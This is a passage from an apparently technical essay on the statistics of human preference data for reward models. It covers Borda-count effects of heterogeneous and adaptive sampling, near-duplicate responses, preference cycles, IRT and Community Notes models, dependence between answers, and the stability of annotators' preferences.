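*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and to unequal sampling, where the count weights each opponent by how often it appears in the data. In one of the paper's examples, two groups disagree about which of two responses is best, and raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% changes the winner, even with infinite data. Such a small change is enough because the two leading responses split the pooled choices almost exactly in half. The reversal in the table doesn't need a near-tie, but it does need a large change in sampling, which adaptive selection produces.

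The researchers also looked for the problem in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question, with four possible answers, asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third answer first, although Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning each ranked it second or third. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the winner. The researchers picked this question as an illustration and inferred the comparisons from a choice model, so the example shows that reversals can happen with realistic opinions but does not measure how often they do.

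Borda count also rewards misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the example above, if the 60% who rank A first falsely said they preferred C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win.

### Why more labels can't recover the average

The scores need not even approximate how much people like each response on average, because the pooled choices don't contain that information. Suppose 80% of annotators choose A over B with probability 0.7, and the other 20% do so with probability 0.01. A wins 56.2% of comparisons, but the average score gap is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.24, in favour of B. If everyone instead chose A with probability 0.562, the average gap would be +0.25, in favour of A. The pooled data are the same in both cases, so no method can determine from them which response has the higher average score.

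Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for annotators who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noisy choice. It matters most when a minority has strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which does serious harm to the few who need them. But giving strong preferences more weight could let a small group with extreme views decide what everyone sees.

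### Near-duplicate responses

A chatbot can also change the weights of the comparisons by producing many similar responses. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the rewards that standard training learns. They tested this with descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance, judged by a language model simulating three types of annotator. The romance descriptions had the highest average reward in the original data, but the art descriptions did after they added near-copies.

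The proposed fix weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. A comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. When a near-copy of a response is added, the two split the original's weight, and the other weights barely change. With this weighting, the average rewards for the three subjects stayed about the same.

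The method requires a measure of distance between texts, but two answers with similar wording can differ in important ways, such as when one gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The proof also assumes that every pair is compared many times, which is not true of reward-model data. Even if the weighting works perfectly, the result is still a Borda count, computed against a more even set of opponents.

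Weights can also correct for adaptive selection. If the program records its probability of selecting each pair, the developer can weight each label by one over that probability. In the example with A, B and C, if the program asked about B–C a tenth as often, giving each of those answers ten times the weight would restore B as the winner. This fails for pairs that the program never selects, which is another reason to choose some comparisons at random.

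### Cycles in pooled choices

Sometimes no ranking fits the pooled choices. If a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or 2.08. Under a Bradley–Terry model they must add up to zero, because each is the difference between two scores and the scores cancel around the cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

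Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect such cycles to the features a reward model uses. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the model must give them the same score, which hides part of the conflict. Richer features reduce the error from treating different responses as the same, but they can reveal more cycles that no score can fit. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

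Extra features can't worsen the best fit a reward model could achieve, because the model can give them no weight. The higher error with more features probably comes from how the researchers trained or restricted the models. Cycles still limit what better features can achieve, and a developer who keeps enlarging the reward model to remove the remaining error may be trying to fit a disagreement between people.

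### More traits, ideal points and types

Multidimensional IRT gives each person several traits and each item a separate discrimination for each of them:

P(positive answer) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − b)

The earlier caution example extends to this form, with the person's weight on each quality as a separate trait. As with a reward model's features, estimating D weights without a prior takes at least D varied comparisons, and here each person must supply them. If the qualities are not specified in advance, rotating all the people and all the items by the same angle leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data don't determine which direction to call "caution". The analyst must fix the axes by convention or by including items that measure only one trait.

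Ideal-point models have the same difficulty when the space has many dimensions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, reduce the number of answers needed by placing each person's ideal at a weighted average of K prototypes, which the model learns from everyone's data:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights are never negative and add up to one. A new user only has to give enough answers to estimate the K weights. In the paper's analysis of a simple version, the number of answers needed per person grows with K rather than with the number of features D, provided there are at least on the order of D² users. For 64 features, that would be about 4,000 users.

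PAL was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with two groups of users. After ten answers from each new user, it predicted their other choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for ordinary DPO, which ignores who is choosing. However, the preferences in this version of the data were generated from length alone, with most users favouring longer summaries and the rest shorter ones, which is about the easiest case for two prototypes. The version of PAL that achieved this result also replaces distances from an ideal point with a score that depends on the prompt, so the result isn't strong evidence for ideal points.

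PAL can't represent a person outside the range of its prototypes. If the prototypes' ideal answers are 100 and 300 words long, PAL models someone who wants 500 words as wanting at most 300. It also can't represent someone who likes both 100 and 300 words but dislikes 200, because preferences based on a single ideal point have only one peak.

Mixture models, which assign people to types like the traditionalists and liberals in the last section, work well for the divided annotators, but they require data that shows which answers came from the same person. Suppose two types of people answer yes-or-no questions. The unknowns are the share of people in one type and, for each question, each type's probability of saying yes. With two questions there are five unknowns, but the four possible patterns of answers provide only three independent proportions. With three questions there are seven unknowns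 and seven independent proportions, so each person must answer at least three questions. Many more answers are necessary if the types are similar or the annotators make mistakes.

Two labels per annotator are enough for a smaller repair. If the score gap between two responses has an average of m across people and a variance of V, the pooled probability is approximately

σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. It is negative when m is positive, so disagreement pulls the pooled probability towards 50%. With m = 1 and V = 1, about 69% of choices favour the better response instead of 73%, and an ordinary fit would put the gap at 0.78. Shirali and colleagues use two labels from the same annotator to estimate V, then correct the DPO loss for it. The correction is only approximate. They also studied an ideal case in which every type of user labels every comparison. Even then, any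 DPO-style loss that is certain to find the right answer must discard the comparisons on which the types disagree. They conclude that using all the data efficiently requires a separate reward model for each type, which costs more to train and store.

### Separating quality from viewpoint

Community Notes treats disagreement as something to model and then remove. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

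μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's leniency, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product f_u f_n is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, is what remains after accounting for these terms, and the system uses it to measure helpfulness. X shows a note publicly only if its intercept is high enough and it passes some further checks.

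Suppose μ is 0.5 and no rater is especially lenient. One note gets an average of 0.8 from raters at +1 and from raters at −1. Another gets 1 from the 80% of raters at +1 and 0 from the 20% at −1, so its average is also 0.8. The model can distinguish the two notes, which a simple average can't, by giving the first an intercept of 0.3 and the second an intercept of 0 with a viewpoint of 0.5.

However, the ratings alone don't determine this result. If the analyst places the same raters at 0.4 and −1.6, the partisan note gets an intercept of 0.3 and every prediction stays the same. A penalty on large values resolves the ambiguity, and it is five times as heavy for intercepts as for viewpoints. As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, the model therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, and only a note with broad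 appeal gets a high intercept. "Helpfulness apart from viewpoint" depends on this modelling choice as well as on what raters think.

The model could also work for comparisons, where the rater's leniency cancels out and the log-odds become (i_A − i_B) + f_u(f_A − f_B). But it needs many judgments per person and per response. Andreou and Sirivianos kept only raters with at least ten ratings and notes with at least five, and the median note had 37. A developer with one comparison per response would have to predict each response's intercept and viewpoint from its text.

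Li and colleagues proposed training models to write notes using the intercept as the reward. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, then calculate the intercept from those ratings. They did not carry out the training, and they warned that it could produce bland notes that are good mainly in that nobody objects to them. It could also produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, because raters can only reward what looks helpful.

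AI-written notes have since become common. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a system that combines a standard Grok model with one given additional training on Community Notes data. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that reached "Helpful" status, though people still did all the rating. They don't report using the intercept as a training reward, so their system doesn't test the 2025 proposal. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of a different AI writer, found that the AI's notes were less likely than human ones to receive "Not Helpful" status, but also less likely to be rated "Helpful" overall. Bland writing could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that the AI submitted its notes later and they collected fewer ratings.

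A single viewpoint scale also hides some kinds of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret their first axis as left against right and their second as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided them little on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Adding the second axis to the model wouldn't by itself get the more divisive notes published, because their intercepts are low in both versions. It would show that they have strong support at one end of the second axis, whereas the one-axis model makes them look merely mediocre. The platform would still have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides or just one.

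### How many dimensions real data support

The second axis in Community Notes seems to reflect differences among raters, not just among topics. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from notes that weren't about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict how the raters would rate notes on those topics. Adding the second dimension to the first reduced the error by a further 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, and this improvement disappeared when they shuffled the positions among raters. There is less support for calling the axis "trust in institutions", because the second dimension in this test correlated only weakly with the axis they had given that name.

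There is less evidence about chatbot preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and measured how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between responses. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. A single scale fits the combined data worse, as expected when annotators follow different instructions for each set.

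The spread of scores was useful even though the model never learned which instructions applied. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution reduced this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

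Other data show little sign of a second dimension. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between AI-generated images, Chen and colleagues beat the previous best model even with one prototype, which cannot represent differences between users. They suggest that strict instructions, monitoring of annotators, and heavy reliance on a few contributors may have made such datasets more uniform than people's tastes are. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a similar finding from political science, that one dimension can fit legislators' votes well when parties are strongly polarised, even if the legislators differ on several issues.

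The number of dimensions depends on the instructions and the choice of annotators as well as on people's preferences. If annotators are asked to apply the developer's rules, a single dimension may only mean that they followed those rules. To learn how users differ, a developer would have to let people judge by their own standards and collect several answers from each person.

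## When one answer depends on another

Even if one trait is enough to explain the answers, ten answers provide ten times as much information as one only if each adds something new. The formulas for information and standard errors assume that each does, and so does reward-model training. The training objective that Liu and colleagues give has one equally weighted term per comparison, whether ten annotators made the comparisons or one tired annotator made them all.

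### Independence once the trait is known

For a respondent with trait θ, the formula for local independence is:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × P(y₂ | θ) × … × P(yₙ | θ)

Answers can still be correlated across users under this assumption. Suppose half of users choose the more cautious response 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Across all users, the answers to two such comparisons have a correlation of 0.64, because the first answer is good evidence of which half a user is in. Within each half, the correlation is zero. Developers should want the correlation across users, because without it the comparisons would have no common trait to measure. The assumption fails when answers are still related among people with the same θ.

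Checking pairs of answers isn't quite enough, as van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023) note in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*. Suppose an annotator picks at random in two comparisons, then in a third picks the left-hand response if the first two picks were on the same side and the right-hand one otherwise. Any two picks are independent, but together they determine the third.

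When a model measures responses instead of people, the condition is the same, with the responses' scores in place of θ.

### Shared material and shared impressions

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a student who misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Van Rijn and colleagues cite an analysis of PISA, the international survey of school students, which found leftover dependence both within and between groups of questions that shared material. This dependence affected the estimated variance of ability within countries. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the equivalent in AI benchmarks, where questions may share a passage or a prompt template.

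Two comparisons that share a response can be correlated even when the responses' scores are known. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, but an annotator forms one impression of each and sticks to it. All six rankings are equally likely, and A comes first in two of them, so A beats both B and C with probability 1/3. If the two verdicts were independent, that probability would be 1/4. Their correlation is 1/3. For the same reason, a ranking of ten responses does not contain 45 independent comparisons. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings, so one ranking holds at most 22 bits of information, while 45 independent choices could hold 45.

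A single impression can also affect several ratings of the same response, which psychologists call a halo effect. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) studied something close to this with an AI judge in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. The judge marks whether a response meets each criterion on a list, and an IRT model treats the criteria as items and the response's quality as the trait. The researchers corrupted the verdicts in several ways, keeping the expected number of errors the same, and measured how much each kind of corruption changed the training signal.

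The IRT model did better than a simple count of criteria met in all 19 settings when the errors fell on a fixed 30% of the criteria, by an average of 5.1 points on a similarity scale where 100 is a perfect match. It did worse than the count in all 19, by an average of 1.2 points, when the errors were undeserved passes for longer responses. An IRT model can give less weight to a few unreliable criteria, but it can't distinguish quality from leniency that raises many of a response's verdicts together.

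### Order and session

A judge who tends to pick the first response also makes dependent choices, because earlier picks help predict the next one even when the scores are known. The clearest measurements of this tendency come from AI judges, which now supply many preference labels.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which AI judges saw pairs of texts in both orders. In the median run, the winner changed with the order for 40% of the pairs, and the range was 8% to 84%. Some of this could be indecision, since a judge choosing at random would switch winners half the time. But indecision can't explain why the share of picks that went to the text shown first ranged from 11% to 92%.

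Other judges are more balanced. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the GPT-4o-mini result was statistically significant. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. An even split can still hide order effects that differ in direction between tasks. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) had AI judges rank several texts at once. One judge put the first text last in 67% of its rankings for humour, but in only 4% when the texts also varied in persuasiveness.

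*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that an AI judge picked the response the human chose 63.0% of the time when that response came first and 69.3% when it came second. If all the pairs were alike, moving a response from first to second would add 0.28 to its log-odds of winning, while the gap in quality would add about 0.67 for the better response.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the order in which two responses are shown matters most when they are close in quality. The logistic curve predicts this even if the order bias is constant. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of the first response raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% in an even match, but only from 95% to 97% when that response is already ahead by 3 log-odds. Adaptive selection favours close pairs, so it also tends to favour the pairs that order affects most.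 Close pairs are hard for other reasons too. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that order did not fully explain why AI judges agreed less with people on difficult cases.

These figures don't show how much order affects human annotators. *PerSo* also recorded people's choices, but the correct answer was usually the second option in the examples they saw, so a preference for the second option could just mean that they chose correctly.

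Answers from the same session can be related too. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) discusses a reading program in which a student's health and mood on a given day could affect all of that day's answers. An AI judge's tendencies can also differ between runs. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice in one day and picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

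Suppose fatigue makes an annotator click at random in half of their sessions, and in the other half they follow the scores with β = 1. When two responses' scores differ by 2, the annotator picks the better one 88% of the time in an alert session and 50% of the time in a tired one. The correctness of two answers from the same session then has a correlation of 0.17.

A shifting reference point has a similar effect on ratings. After a run of poor responses, an annotator may approve a mediocre one that they would have rejected an hour earlier. If the annotator's standard is 0.5 units higher than usual in half of the sessions and 0.5 units lower in the other half, verdicts on borderline responses within the same session have a correlation of 0.06. The shift cancels out in comparisons, as severity does.

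### What dependence costs

Small correlations matter when there are many answers. Suppose a cluster contains n answers, each with variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independence would give v/n, so the second factor shows how far the usual formula is off.

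| Answers per cluster | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.90 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 5.90 | 17.33 |

With ten answers per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times what it would be if the answers were independent, so the ten are worth about 5.3 independent answers. Each further answer from the same cluster adds less, and at this correlation even a thousand are worth fewer than ten independent ones. The shifting standard in the last example produces a correlation of only 0.06, but fifty ratings from one session would still be worth about 13 independent ones.

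A stopping rule that assumes independence will therefore end a test too early. The Rasch test described earlier needed at least 41 items to reach a standard error of 0.30. If its answers came in clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the program would still stop at 41, but the real standard error would be about 0.40. Reaching 0.30 would take about 77 items. This error is in addition to the inflated reliability that adaptive pairing can produce.

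### Detecting dependence from residuals

The usual check is Q3, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It is the correlation between two items' residuals across everyone who answered both. These are the residuals used to test for one dimension, here simply y − p. If θ explains everything the items have in common, the residuals should be nearly uncorrelated.

The residuals won't be exactly uncorrelated, because the analyst estimates θ from the same answers. If a person's estimate is too high, all of their residuals will tend to be too low, but fitting the estimate to the answers also makes the residuals balance out. With J items, this balancing typically gives Q3 an average of about −1/(J − 1). *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which scores documents on five criteria, flags any pair whose Q3 is above 0.2 or below −0.2. With five items, the typical average would already be about −0.25, so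 a fixed cut-off is safer for long tests than for short rubrics.

Yazdani and colleagues instead simulated verdicts from their fitted model, in which local independence holds exactly, and ran the same check on the real and simulated verdicts. The average residual correlation was no higher in the real data. But among criteria with the most similar wording, 13.7% to 23.5% of pairs had verdicts that were more alike than the model predicted, compared with 10.3% to 12.2% in the simulations. The judge saw one criterion at a time, so seeing the criteria together can't explain this difference.

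The average also does not show dependence in the other direction. The threshold should have flagged 5% of all pairs, but it flagged an average of 14% across the four datasets, and more than half of the flagged pairs had residuals that were less alike than expected. This could happen if the criteria measure qualities that trade off against each other, such as brevity and completeness.

*Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* treats leftover correlation between answers as a sign of either a second trait or a shared passage or session. Q3 doesn't show which is responsible. A developer can distinguish them by rearranging the questions. A missing trait is the more likely cause if questions with similar content stay correlated wherever they appear, and the session is more likely if the correlation shifts to whichever questions are now close together.

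Most reward-model data have only one label per comparison, so no group of people has answered the same two items. The developer can still check whether residuals from the same session, annotator or prompt are more alike than residuals from different ones. This gives an average correlation for each kind of cluster to use in the variance formula.

### Repairing the model and the design

A testlet is a group of items that share material. Testlet models, which Bradlow, Wainer and Wang proposed in 1999, add a term for each person's luck with each group:

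P(correct answer) = σ(a(θ + γ − b))

Here γ has a mean of zero and a variance V that the analyst estimates. A student who knows the subject of a passage has a positive γ for all of its questions. Answers about one passage can only measure θ + γ, so the standard error of θ from that passage alone can't fall below √V. If V is 0.25, the program has to move on to another passage to get the standard error below 0.5.

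The same idea works for comparisons. The log-odds that annotator k prefers A to B become

s(A) − s(B) + u_k(A) − u_k(B) + c_k z

where u_k is the annotator's lasting personal opinion of a response, c_k is their preference for the first position, and z is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. Statisticians call the u and γ terms random effects because the model treats them as draws from a distribution. Estimating them requires several judgments from each annotator, including some that share a response. The developer can also leave the model alone and correct the standard errors by resampling whole annotators or prompts instead of single labels.

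Preventing dependence is often easier than correcting for it. If being shown first adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds of winning and A always comes first, A will win 62% of comparisons against an equally good response, however many labels the developer buys. Randomising the order brings A's win rate back to 50%, but it also makes real differences look slightly smaller unless the model includes a term for order. For example, a response that is better by 1 in log-odds wins 72% of comparisons instead of 73%.

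An AI judge can see every pair of responses in both orders. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, leaving out pairs where the judge's verdict changed with the order shifted its measured preference for AI-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42. But leaving these pairs out also creates bias. Suppose a judge has no preference for either position and picks A 60% of the time. Among the pairs where its two verdicts agree, A wins 69%. Counting a split verdict as half a win for each response avoids this exaggeration.

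Spacing means spreading related comparisons across annotators or sessions. This takes more time than grouping them, because an annotator who judges ten pairs of responses to one prompt together reads the prompt only once. At the table's factor of 1.9, ten grouped comparisons give about as much information as 5.3 separate ones, so grouping is worthwhile only if the ten take less time than the 5.3.

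### Does adaptive selection break the assumption?

An adaptive program chooses each question based on earlier answers, so the answers seem dependent by design. In a two-question version of an example test from van Rijn and colleagues, everyone starts with item A, of difficulty 0. Those who get it wrong receive the easier item B, of difficulty −1, and those who get it right receive the harder item C, of difficulty 1. Someone with θ = 0 answers the second question correctly 73% of the time after a wrong first answer and 27% after a right one. The first answer therefore helps predict the second, even though θ is known.

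Mislevy and Chang (2000) resolve this paradox in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*. The argument has four steps.

1. Local independence is about answers to particular items. It says that a person's chance of answering C correctly depends on θ and C, and not on whether they got A right. It says nothing about "the second question", which is a different item for different people.
2. The program chooses items using only the recorded answers. Two people with the same record have the same chance of receiving C next, whatever their abilities.
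3. The probability of the whole record, both the items and the answers, is therefore a product of two factors:

   P(record | θ) = [product of P(item | earlier record)] × [product of P(answer | θ, item)]

4. The first factor doesn't contain θ. It multiplies the likelihood of every value of θ by the same number, so it cancels when we compare those values or apply Bayes' rule.

The estimate of θ is therefore the same as if a fixed test had contained those items. Statisticians call this kind of selection ignorable. *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* (Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, 2024) proves a corresponding result for estimating the properties of the items, as long as the analysis includes all the answers that guided the selection.

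The argument applies only to inferences that use the likelihood of the observed data. Significance tests and claims about bias also depend on what other data could have been observed, which adaptive selection changes. In the stopping-rule example from comparative judgement, a coin lands heads with probability p. Two tails and then a head have likelihood p(1 − p)² whether the plan was to toss three times or to stop at the first head, but the average share of heads differs between the two plans.

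The usual standard error still works well in a long adaptive test. The residual y − p averages zero given everything that came before, no matter how the program chose the item, so earlier residuals don't predict later ones. Martingale theory covers sequences with this property, and *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) applies it to adaptive tests. The standard error is less reliable when tests are short or comparisons are sparse, as the stretched essay scores showed.

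Adaptive selection also distorts the checks for dependence. In the two-question example, everyone who saw item B got item A wrong. So among people with θ = 0 who saw B, 73% have the pattern "A wrong, B right", but the expected share would be 50% × 73%, or 37%, if the check ignored the routing. The difference would look like strong dependence even though there is none. Van Rijn and colleagues simulated two-stage tests in which local independence held, and the unadjusted check's false-alarm rate was far from the intended one. Adjusting for the routing largely fixed this. If the selection rule is too complicated for an exact adjustment, the developer can simulate the whole adaptive procedure from the fitted model and compare the real residuals with the simulated ones.

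### When selection can't be ignored

The second step fails if the program uses information that the analysis leaves out. Jewsbury and colleagues compared two designs that look alike in the data. Test takers received easy, medium or hard items based on their earlier answers in one design, and based on outside information about their ability in the other, as when a survey gives harder questions to people with more education. The table shows the average bias in the estimated discrimination of the easy, medium and hard items.

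| What determined the items | Analysis ignores the groups | Analysis treats the groups as separate populations |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Outside information | −0.20 to −0.15 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

When the program chose questions using outside information, the analysis has to include the groups, because they carry information about ability that the answers don't fully contain. When it used recorded answers, including the groups counts those answers twice, which does more harm than leaving the groups out in the first case. A developer therefore has to know how the program chose each question, and can't work that out from the labels.

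The damage also depends on what the developer is estimating. Glas (2006), in *Violations of ignorability in computerized adaptive testing*, found that outside information and letting people change earlier answers caused no gross bias in people's estimated abilities when the item properties were already known. Both did cause bias when the analyst was calibrating the items from the same data.

There are many ways to make this mistake with preference data. A chatbot might use someone's past conversations to decide which values to ask about, or annotators might choose the prompts they find interesting. A developer might use an early batch of labels to select later comparisons and then discard that batch as low quality. Discarding the early labels would make them outside information, so the developer should keep them in the model, with a lower estimated reliability if necessary.

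Ignorable selection is harmless only if the model of the answers is right. In the earlier example with three responses, a program could use only the recorded answers to decide to drop the predictable comparison, which would change the winner. That selection would be ignorable in Mislevy and Chang's sense, but the model would be wrong, because one set of Bradley–Terry scores can't fit a population with two rankings.

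The first step fails if earlier questions change the answers to later ones. Suppose each question about caution makes a user think more about risk and adds 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing the cautious response next time. Two users start out indifferent, and by chance only the first picks the cautious response. The program then asks the first user three more questions about caution and asks the second about humour. The first user's chances of picking the cautious response rise to 57%, 65% and 71%, so the program will tend to rate this user as valuing caution, partly because of its own questions.

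Keeping a full record of the answers doesn't solve this, because the model has no term for the effect of earlier questions on later answers. The developer could add one, but adaptive selection makes it hard to estimate, since the users who receive many questions about caution are mostly those who already gave cautious answers. Randomising part of the sequence helps because the order of those questions no longer depends on earlier answers. PISA reversed the second and third stages of its 2018 reading test for a quarter of students to reduce the effects of question position. A developer could similarly ask a random group of users the most important comparison first, and check whether their choices differ from those of users who reach it after ten other questions.

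## Whether answers reveal stable and comparable preferences

Even with independent answers and a complete record, the trait must stay fixed while the questions measure it, and each item must relate to the trait in the same way for every group and occasion (measurement invariance). These assumptions are fairly safe for an hour-long arithmetic test, but less so when an annotator grades a chatbot's reply about a politician and has never considered what a good reply would be.

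### What a changed answer can mean

People can change their answers without contradicting a preference model. If an annotator picks A with probability p each time, two independent answers to the same comparison differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is 50% when the responses are equally good, 21% when their scores differ by 2, and 9% when their scores differ by 3.

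*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested ten people after three days on 75 pairs of chatbot responses they had already judged. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which is what we would expect if they picked their favourite 80% of the time in each round. Agreement was 74% for preferences they had first called strong and 59% for slight ones. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance, but the researchers kept only strong preferences for their reward model.

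Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people's answers change for several reasons, which need different treatment. A genuine preference persists across occasions and wordings. People construct other preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a new wording can produce a new answer. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions were nearly unrelated to their earlier answers.

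Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But a non-attitude contains no preference to learn, and if the answers depend on the wording, a reward model trained on them may learn that dependence too.

### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri's team looked for inconsistency in the 100-point ratings from PRISM and PluriHarms, which Raj also used. They searched for very similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

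The resulting rates are hard to interpret. For PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) are inconsistent in the main table, but 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) are inconsistent in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. More than half of the 136 pairs also involved different responses, which an annotator may reasonably grade differently.

The best evidence is 44 cases in which an annotator gave different grades to an identical response from the same model to the same prompt. One person graded the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as misreading the task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. Large reversals therefore happen, but these cases can't show how often, because they exclude repeats that received similar grades. The classification is also partly a judgment about content. The researchers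 called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the exchange, so they put every greeting in that category.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was. No prompts were repeated, but Ghafouri's team found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent. In those three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

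However, the average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between the two reactor prompts, so annotators as a group saw a difference that the researchers did not. A shift shared by all annotators comes from the prompts, and an IRT model can represent it by giving each prompt its own difficulty. Only the remaining differences in ratings could be evidence of unstable preferences.

### What filtering removed

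The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix doesn't support that figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, which may explain the published figure, but the second count comes from keeping the inconsistent annotators.

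Li, Mire and colleagues also chose 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can reverse a majority. We should expect fewer reversals in a dataset with more clear-cut prompts.

The paper also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but that figure is the difference between the two halves of the annotators. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

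For each annotator, the filter divides the variance of ratings across different prompts on one harm theme by the variance expected for random prompts that the same person rated. This doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose one annotator rates six prompts about weapons 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85, in order of seriousness, and another rates them all above 90. If their other ratings vary equally, the first annotator looks far less consistent, although each might repeat the same ratings next week.

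Annotators who looked inconsistent were also more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Some of that correlation may come from the ceiling on the scale, because someone who rates most of the harmful prompts near 100 has little room to vary within a theme.

So the filter may remove people with a distinct view of harm. Ghafouri's team reply that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, which suggests that the filter doesn't target any familiar group. But in Li, Mire and colleagues' analysis, those traits also explained little of the variance in harm ratings (2.3%, or 6.9% with interactions between traits). People with a permissive standard of harm could therefore be a distinct population even if they differ in age, race and party.

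Repeating identical prompts would help settle this, and would also help settle the case of the careful dissenters discussed earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether filtering by their measure improves reward models.

### The same kidney case, up to twenty times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions a day for up to ten days over two weeks. Six cases appeared every day, or twice a day in the second study, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers measured how often participants went against the choice they made more often in each repeated case.

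In the second study, the 52 participants changed their answers 1% of the time or less for three cases on which nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time for three controversial cases. Only five participants never changed an answer to any of the six cases. The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across both studies, but the upper end doesn't match the averages in the tables.

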